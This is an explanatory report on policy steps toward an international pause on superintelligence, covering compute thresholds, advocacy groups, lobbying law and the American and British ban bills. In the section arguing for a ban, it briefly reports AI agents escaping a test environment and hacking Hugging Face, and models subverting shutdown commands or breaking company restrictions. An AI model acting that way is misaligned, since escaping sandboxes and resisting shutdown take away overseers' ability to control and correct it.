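# Near-term policy steps toward an international pause on superintelligence

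## What a pause on superintelligence would mean and who works toward it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but the leading AI companies are working towards it. Several advocacy organisations want governments to agree that nobody will build it until there is a safe way to do so. No government has made that commitment, so the organisations spend much of their effort on steps short of such an agreement. They favour these steps partly because each should make the agreement more likely or easier to enforce.

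### What the terms mean

The definition of superintelligence matters once it is in a law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to outlaw superintelligence. The summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a news report published after the bill was introduced, instead describes the first category as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. A ban with the summary's wording would apply once AI matched human performance, which is earlier than a ban with the news report's wording would.

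American official usage is also confusing, because the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general since September 2026. According to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the term. The two countries' dialogue on "superintelligence" therefore deals with incident alerts and the testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is not a negotiation about whether to build ASI.

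A pause is a temporary stop to specified AI development until a stated condition is met. The best-known request for one is an open letter of March 2023, which the AI laboratories did not follow. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

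A ban is a legal prohibition that lasts unless a new decision lifts it. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban ASI and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has issued safety rules, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development without stopping it. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from large amounts of data. A passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the reasons as better security for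 the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves more as its makers intend. Smaller-scale research continued inside the company, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so the delay counts as pacing, although headlines called it a pause. Amodei also distinguishes the two, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

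The largest of the four is an international halt agreement, under which states stop development leading to superintelligence and check that the others have stopped too. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while keeping current, safe AI applications available.

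A pause may last as long as a ban if the condition for lifting it is never met, so the two are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would permit the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their developers could guarantee safety. It accepts that such a guarantee may be impossible, in which case it would never permit them. Ending a pause would still require only a judgment that its condition had been met, whereas ending a ban would require a legislature to reverse its decision.

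### Why advocates want an international agreement

The central fear is loss of control. Developers shape an AI system by training it, but they have no reliable way to set or inspect the goals it ends up with. If a system had unintended goals and could plan and act better than its developers, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues also warn of misuse by malicious actors and instability between states. Amodei also takes the risk seriously, but thinks that the right choices by developers and governments can make it "very small".

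If advocates of a pause are right about the danger, a country that stopped alone would still be exposed to a system built elsewhere, and it would give up the commercial and military advantages of better AI. A state that expects its rival to continue therefore has little reason to stop, even if it would much prefer that both did. MIRI calls this a coordination problem. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. This is why advocates emphasize verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

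Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. If both estimates are roughly correct, a one-year American pause would use up the entire lead and leave most of the safety work undone.

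One country could still move first. PauseAI holds that individual countries can and should pause now, above all the United States, which is home to nearly all the leading companies. It argues for a global agreement because nobody will hold to a long pause alone. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

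### Why the proposals centre on computing power

An agreement needs something that inspectors can count, and the chips that train advanced AI are a better candidate than software. They are physical and expensive, and they come through a very narrow supply chain, whereas software takes up no space and anyone can copy it. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's fabrication machines come exclusively from the Dutch company ASML. A government that could monitor those firms and the large data centres would know a good deal about who could train which AI systems.

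The scale of an AI model's training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs. A compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which a rule applies. PauseAI and the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill both use 10²⁵, while MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴, a tenth of that. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had already exceeded both thresholds by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. MIRI's limit would therefore prohibit anyone from repeating a training run that OpenAI completed before the spring of 2023.

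AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. MIRI prices 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, and compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Running for a month, 16 H100s perform on the order of 10²² FLOP. Taking 10²² as the figure, a developer would need 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and 16,000 chips, costing about $500 million, to reach 10²⁵, before any spending on buildings or electricity. The university laboratory would need more than eight years to reach 10²⁴ with its 16 chips. Rules on large clusters can therefore support rules on training without affecting most small users.

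This arithmetic holds only if training methods don't improve. If researchers could train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the $500 million project would become a $50 million one and could fall below a threshold meant to cover it. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. This is why MIRI's draft restricts some research as well as training, and why the House bill would have the head of the new department adjust its threshold every year. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less so.

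In October 2026, more than two dozen academics, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in making chips that can train new frontier models. Manufacturers would instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model, for instance to answer a question. Holliday told Nautilus that such chips could run models efficiently but would be of no practical use for training.

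### The organisations

MIRI was among the first organisations to argue that AI more capable than humans could escape human control. Its Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, researches what a halt would have to contain and how states could verify it. The team concedes that the political will for its proposal does not yet exist. MIRI outlines a route that starts with much smaller commitments, and does not expect governments to go straight to a treaty.

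PauseAI works mainly through volunteers and public campaigns. It calls for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, with an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs and the release of new models. PauseAI US is a separate American non-profit. Its *Donate to help pause AI* describes two lines of work, building a grassroots movement and lobbying lawmakers, both meant to bring about an international pause on dangerous development of frontier (most capable) models. The group believes that public pressure changes which policies politicians will consider.

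ControlAI, a London-based non-profit, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its staff brief legislators, and it encourages members of the public to write to their representatives.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the 2023 open letter, does policy research, makes grants and runs public campaigns, with more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe. In September 2026, *Statement*, by its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license advanced AI, to make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. It also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems that then do the same. Any government could pass these measures as national laws without waiting for a treaty.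 FLI also defends state AI laws. Its March 2026 *Statement*, by Jones (2026), attacks the White House's request that Congress pre-empt them, that is, displace them with a federal law on the same subject.

The Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan American group, lobbies for federal and state safety legislation. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, its senior policy manager, Knapp (2026), urges Congress to pass rules on transparency, oversight and incident reporting, and not to let the dispute over pre-emption block them. Knapp does not argue for a pause, and supporting these rules does not imply supporting one. The Alliance's work is relevant here because a government that wanted to halt AI development would first need the kind of information such laws produce.

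### Where things stand in December 2026

The existing commitments come from companies, American states and national governments. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that AI executives promised at the White House to "self-police". Anthropic also has its voluntary delay. Some states have binding laws. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, but it doesn't limit what they may build. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.

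Washington and Beijing agreed that month on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. On 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", but Trump admitted that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

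There is no agreement on a halt yet, and the American bill for a ban is still in committee in both chambers of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda. Trump has said he will not allow rules that stifle the technology.

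## How advocacy researchers find and compare possible steps

The American ban bill is in committee and there are no negotiations on a halt, so organisations that want a halt must choose which smaller measures to work on. Their researchers study draft treaties and pending bills, talk to legislative staff, and estimate which measures could pass and how much each would help. Most of these researchers work for groups that chose their goal before the research began, which affects how much others can rely on the results.

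### Two directions of research

Some researchers start from a finished agreement and work backwards to what it would require. To enforce the training limit in MIRI's draft, for example, inspectors would have to check what large clusters of chips were doing. Scher and colleagues argue that, with current technology, inspectors cannot do this unless they know where the chips are. A halt agreement therefore needs a record of chip locations, and a government can begin compiling one for its own territory before signing anything. An appendix to the draft lists immediate measures based on this kind of reasoning. Another appendix arranges such measures in stages, beginning with a joint American and Chinese declaration, though Scher and colleagues present the sequence as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

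Much of the work that reasons backward from a pause still consists of open questions. Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They focus on what they call an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. One question is which computing equipment governments would have to monitor once a halt began. They say that many of the questions are still one or two steps away from a well-defined research project, and they expect to make progress on only a few.

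Other researchers work forwards, starting from bills and negotiations already under way and looking for ones that would help bring about a halt. They may publicly endorse a bill or ask its sponsor to change the text. They may also try to add their measure to the annual defence and spending bills, which are almost the only ones Congress has to pass.

Working backwards can lead to measures that no legislator will sponsor, and working forwards can lead to measures that pass easily but bring a halt no closer. Measures found both ways, such as chip location verification, are more promising. According to Kraus in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the bipartisan Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. A halt agreement would also need to cover chips that stay in the United States, so the bill would supply only part of what MIRI's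 draft requires.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group that lobbied Congress from 2023 to 2025, worked mainly in the forward direction. It drafted a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, to give legislators a complete text to discuss. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI to undergo private audits, and allowed a small new government office to block a model's release if it found the audit inadequate. It also covered liability and emergency powers, and required wholesalers to report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter.

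CAIP published the first version in April 2024. A year later, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, it issued a version that its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, called more "Republican-friendly". The new version relied more on private auditors and less on a government bureaucracy.

CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that congressional staff usually responded to talk of a ban or pause with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting, while proposals for mandatory audits led to further meetings and invitations to comment on bills. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw nothing CAIP could do to bring it about.

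Green-Lowe did think that the model bill would make a later pause quicker. The federal government had no list of the country's data centres. He estimated that it would need at least several months to hire experts, agree on standards and gather data before it could order any company to stop, and the bill would have started that work in advance. He also wanted a text ready for the next crisis. Congress became alarmed about AI in spring 2023, but he said the safety movement missed the opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a political network to support one.

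Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, though Green-Lowe does not name the offices and none of the bills passed. According to Kraus, CAIP closed after two years for lack of funding. The closure is weak evidence against its method, because Congress passed very little in that period and CAIP averaged about six full-time staff. Its record does not show that the method works either, because an office interested in audits may still oppose a law requiring them, and no vote tested whether interest led to support.

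### What the evidence can show

Legislative tracking takes little effort and is easy to check. A tracker lists each bill's sponsors, contents and progress, so a researcher can see whether a bill has support in both parties and whether it has advanced since it was introduced. As of 3 August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual sexual images. Most of the other bills were marked "Introduced", which means little more than that a member of Congress had filed them.

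Steptoe warns that its list is selective. Even a complete list would not show whether a committee chair intended to hold a vote. Bills that have not passed lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends in January 2027.

By meeting with lawmakers and their staff, advocates can learn what an office objects to and whose support it would want first. Green-Lowe reports that staff often asked what some other group thought of CAIP's policy. But usually only the advocates report what happened in a meeting, and they can easily mistake a polite hearing for support. Green-Lowe concedes that even unwelcome groups can often get a meeting or two with junior staff. Meeting counts, such as CAIP's 406 or the 194 that PauseAI US reports, therefore mean little without an account of what the meetings led to.

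The two groups also drew opposite lessons from their work. PauseAI US opens with what it calls "a big ask", a pause, because it believes this makes moderate measures easier to pass. CAIP found that the same request ended the conversation. Both could be right about the offices they visited, but this kind of evidence goes out of date quickly. A researcher relying on CAIP's experience in 2025 probably would not have expected members of both chambers to introduce a bill banning superintelligence the following year, though that bill has not left committee.

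Polls reach people whom lobbyists never meet, but a respondent can favour a pause at no cost and then vote on other issues entirely.

Treaty precedents help answer the narrower question of whether states have ever accepted a particular kind of obligation. As a precedent for inspecting suspected sites, Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Their precedent for monitoring the employment of AI researchers is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. These cases make it harder to claim that no state would ever accept such terms, but they are much weaker evidence that states would accept them for AI, which has far more commercial uses than chemical weapons.

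Some of the precedents that Scher and colleagues report are failures. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions, and the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their draft would make a departing state give up its large AI chip clusters, which goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. A search that covers only signed treaties will miss negotiations that collapsed.

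### What "non-partisan" means in American law

Many of the organisations that do this research call themselves non-partisan, a word with a limited meaning in American tax law. Charities exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates for public office, but they may lobby (try to influence legislation) within limits. Groups exempt under section 501(c)(4), known as social welfare organisations, may lobby without limit. They may also do some campaign work if it is not their main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) charity. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), and it endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety.

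By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges this case by case, using factors such as how much money the charity spends on lobbying and how much time its staff and volunteers give to it. A charity that wants a firmer rule can choose the expenditure test in section 501(h), which sets a dollar limit. For charities that spend between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on their exempt purposes, the limit in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* is $225,000 plus 5 percent of the spending above $1.5 million.

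A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, which is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5 percent of the remaining $500,000. Under the rule given by Political Law Briefing (2026), at most a quarter of this limit, or $62,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, which addresses the public. The charity could put the whole $250,000 into direct lobbying, which addresses legislators and officials. If it spent $290,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the extra $40,000, or $10,000. According to the IRS, it would lose its exemption if its lobbying averaged more than 150 percent of the limit over four years, which for this charity means $375,000 a year.

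The definition of lobbying, in Treasury regulation 56.4911-2 (eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*), matters as much as the limit. A communication counts as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. To count as grassroots lobbying, it must do both and also encourage people to act, for instance by giving them a senator's telephone number. Specific legislation includes proposals that nobody has yet introduced, so a model bill counts. A paper on chip smuggling that takes no view on any legislation would not count as lobbying, even if its author handed it to a senator.

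The regulation also exempts "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". A study can argue for a conclusion, including support for a particular bill, and still qualify as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The charity must not direct the study only at people on one side of the issue, or use it to directly urge readers to contact legislators.

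The regulation's examples concern pesticides. A report on their advantages and disadvantages qualifies for the exemption even if it concludes that the disadvantages are greater and that legislators should act promptly. A "fact sheet" that leaves out contrary experiments does not qualify. A study that supports a Senate bill and names the undecided senators qualifies, unless it also tells readers to write to them. A charity could therefore publish a paper arguing for a ban on superintelligence without using any of its $250,000.

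A charity can lose the exemption later, though. If it prepares a study mainly for a lobbying campaign and then mails the study with a request to contact Congress, the study becomes grassroots lobbying. The study's cost counts towards the limit, except for anything the charity paid six months or more before the mailing. If the charity first distributes the study widely without the request, for example to universities and newspapers, only the cost of the mailing counts.

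Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends the exception to nonprofits as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses". The rule gives campaigning charities a financial reason to include inconvenient facts, but it does not require them to be open-minded about the conclusion.

Bipartisan means supported by members of both main parties. The GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, is bipartisan because its Senate sponsors include a Republican, Josh Hawley, and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal. A neutral researcher has no preference about the outcome, and hardly anyone who works for a pause group is neutral. The Center for AI Policy called itself "a nonpartisan research organization" in a press statement. It worked with both parties, but it also endorsed candidates, which a 501(c)(3) may not do, and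 its purpose was to get AI safety laws passed.

### Comparing three steps

Researchers can rank possible steps by how much each would contribute to a halt agreement, how likely governments are to adopt it, and what it would be worth if no agreement followed. They can also consider how easily a government could reverse it and how it would affect the prospects of other steps.

Reversibility can count for or against a step. Legislators may accept a measure more readily if they can undo it, but a later government can then undo it too. Green-Lowe preferred laws to executive orders because Congress very rarely repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can easily cancel an order, as happened to President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

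The table below applies these criteria to chip-location reporting, a hotline between the United States and China, and an American ban on superintelligence. The scores are guesses meant to show how a comparison works.

| Criterion | Chip-location reporting | US–China hotline | National ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a halt agreement (0–10) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Chance of adoption | 30% | 80% | 5% |
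| Value if no agreement follows (0–10) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Easy to repeal, but the government keeps the data | Either side can stop answering | Only a new act of Congress can lift it |
| Effect on other steps | Helps any rule that depends on counting chips | Keeps officials in contact | Disputed |

Chip-location reporting scores well on contribution because inspections depend on it. Its score is limited because owners can conceal chips, and the concealed ones are the most worrying. Even if no agreement followed, it would help catch smugglers. The hotline has the best chance of adoption, since Washington and Beijing agreed in September on a channel for incidents, but it would not limit anyone's AI development. A ban would bind nearly all the leading companies, but by itself it might gain little time, since Chinese developers are not far behind.

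Multiplying a measure's contribution by its chance of adoption makes more sense than adding the two scores, because a measure that never passes contributes almost nothing directly. By this method, chip-location reporting scores 2.1 (30 percent of 7), the hotline 1.6 and the ban 0.45.

An advocacy group also needs to know how much its own work would change a step's chance of adoption. Green-Lowe made this point about bills to fund voluntary standards, which he expected Congress to pass without CAIP's help once lawmakers turned to AI. Suppose that a year of campaigning would raise the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points for chip-location reporting, 5 for the hotline and 2 for the ban. The gains would be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.18, so the hotline would fall from second place to last. A researcher who thought a halt agreement very unlikely would use the values without an agreement and get 0.5,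 0.2 and 0.04, which would also put chip-location reporting first.

The ban's ranking depends heavily on how campaigning for it affects other steps. If the campaign made chip-location reporting look moderate and raised its chance of adoption by 8 points, the campaign would gain another 0.56, for a total of 0.74. That is slightly more than the gain from campaigning for chip-location reporting directly. If the campaign instead put legislators off and lowered that chance by 3 points, its total would be just below zero. PauseAI US and CAIP disagree about which of these would happen. Much of the dispute over which step should come first depends on this effect, but neither group offers a measurement of it.

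### How far to trust research with a fixed goal

A group committed to a pause can interpret almost any result as progress. PauseAI US argues that the world will still be better off if it wins strong regulation but no pause. That may well be true, but it means few outcomes would count against the strategy. Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios for AI development by rating each as low, middling or high on four kinds of risk. The scenario they favour, an off switch followed by a halt, is the only one without a high rating. The ratings are their own, and it is unclear how far the low ones depend on states keeping to the halt.

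Researchers committed to a goal can still report true findings, and some of their claims require less trust than others. Anyone can check a quotation from a bill or a treaty, so the main danger is selective quotation. Outsiders cannot check CAIP's account of what unnamed staff said in private. Readers can check an estimate of a bill's chances only later, and only if the researcher wrote it down.

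Researchers can also help readers by stating the drawbacks of their own proposals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Barnett and Scher include an appendix on key points of disagreement. CAIP published its model bill in April 2024 but did not finish estimating the total cost of implementing it until its last normal week of work, in 2025.

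Stronger safeguards would take more effort. Before scoring any steps, a group could publish its criteria and weights and state what result would make it drop a step. It could pay a critic of the pause to review the scores, or ask a researcher with no stake in the result to interview a sample of the same congressional offices, including some that had refused to meet its lobbyists. The most useful safeguard would probably be a public record of dated forecasts, such as the chance that a chip-location bill will pass by the end of 2027. After a few years, funders could see which groups had predicted Congress's actions well, whatever their goals.

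## Asking for a legal ban now

ControlAI and PauseAI want legislators to ban superintelligence, or to pause the work that leads to it, without waiting for smaller measures to come first. In September 2026, members of the US Congress and the British House of Commons introduced bills to do this.

### The case for starting with a ban

In September, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for pacing AI development. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He thinks only a worldwide ban would. His claim about slowing down is too strong if researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control superintelligent systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is more hopeful about that than Miotti, who would not take the risk.

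Miotti considers AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy, and does not want to stop it. ControlAI has shown congressional offices of both parties a draft bill that would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. A narrow prohibition should meet less opposition than a pause on all advanced models. It also makes the definition of superintelligence more important, because everything outside it stays legal.

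The argument for acting now draws on the incidents of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their models. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Green-Lowe thinks the movement missed an opportunity in 2023, which is another reason to have a bill ready while legislators are paying attention.

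The American sponsors add that AI companies have already accepted the principle of stopping. A 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if they could not operate their technology safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

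A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made much the same point on 30 November, when they called for shared standards that would not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A law could provide such standards for American companies, though not for Chinese ones. But Altman and Brockman want development to continue past each new level of capability once developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient, which a permanent ban would rule out.

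PauseAI argues that a movement needs one clear demand. Volunteers can explain a pause in a sentence, and the public can see whether a government has ordered one. A demand for audits is easier to water down, because its value depends on details that few supporters will read. PauseAI treats the pause as a means, not the final goal. This helps it answer the charge that it opposes technology, but it makes the demand less clear, since people who agree on a pause may disagree about when to end it.

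### The American bill

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition in those three weeks. Their first summary used "match or exceed" wording that also covered AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That wording is missing from their release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains" and keeps a clause on disempowering humanity. The change probably explains why the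 summary and later news reports disagree.

The pause instead uses the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will reach it. Amazon's Ergo, a model released on 1 December for anyone to download and modify, has 55 billion active parameters, according to Phillips. These are the adjustable numbers it uses to process each token, or small chunk of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for every token, or 330 billion operations per token for Ergo. The pause would therefore cover Ergo if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens. Customers could then no longer fine-tune it, which is one of the uses Amazon advertises.

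The yearly adjustment of the threshold might have to be large. Suppose that better methods let developers train the same model with a third as much computing each year. To keep covering the same models, the secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. A secretary friendly to the industry might raise it instead. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), starts from 10²⁶. According to Congress Docket, it lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve. Requiring approval offers more protection against such a secretary, but it could easily be too slow to keep up with the technology.

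During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on the market could presumably stay there, but their makers could not retrain them, even to correct a fault. The Standard reports that the pause could not end until the department had made its rules and was fully staffed. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

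This condition gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and have it write weak rules, while one who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies would risk what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, although a system that met the definition because it could disempower humanity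 might be very hard to destroy.

The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence everywhere, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. Congress can set such a policy, but the president conducts the negotiations and could pursue them half-heartedly.

The Senate bill is with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill is with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both lapse in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Trump would probably veto a ban, since his Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing of new models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, which is too small for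 an override even if every Democrat supported the ban. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him, the bill has little chance of becoming law before his term ends in January 2029.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. The ban on operation could apply to a British user of a system built abroad.

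Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* gives the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that can seriously damage British security through "its capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to such a system. Chips, training data and research might all qualify, so the bill's effect would depend on how broadly officials interpreted the word. The bill would require the UK to lead efforts towards an international prohibition.

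Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* points out, and MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue and put pressure on the government. The second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, was scheduled for 13 November, but according to Mondaq, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government backing.

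More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel cites a larger coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but they support "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", a weaker commitment than a ban.

### Defining superintelligence before it exists

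Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the American bill would ban. The sponsors' release of 3 September made this objection easy to raise, because it included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban and also described existing AI agents breaking the restrictions that OpenAI had imposed. Their release of 23 September lists subverting shutdown commands only among the abilities that the new department would remove from models.

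Even the later wording is hard to apply. A court might compare an AI system with people in 100 domains and find that it does better than the average adult in 60 but better than the best specialist in only 10. The system would exceed human performance in most domains if the standard were the average adult, but fall far short if it were the best specialist. A developer who faces 20 years in prison needs to know which standard applies, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand.

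The British definition is based on what a system could do to the state rather than on a count of domains. This is closer to what the bill's supporters fear, but it may include software that hardly anyone would call superintelligent. For example, a specialised hacking system that disabled police communications during an attack might count as circumventing human authorities.

ControlAI has also promoted an amendment that would require a kill switch, a means of shutting AI down in an emergency. The government has rejected the idea. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that has three abilities together, which is a narrower definition than the bill's. The hard cases in the table are hypothetical.

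| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| American bill, summary of 3 September | AI that can match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks, or disempower humanity | An office assistant as good as an average graduate |
| American bill, release of 23 September | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or can destroy or disempower humanity | A system that answers questions brilliantly but cannot act by itself |
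| British bill | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming human authorities | A specialised hacking system |
| British amendment | AI that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability | A system that obeys a small group while helping it seize power |

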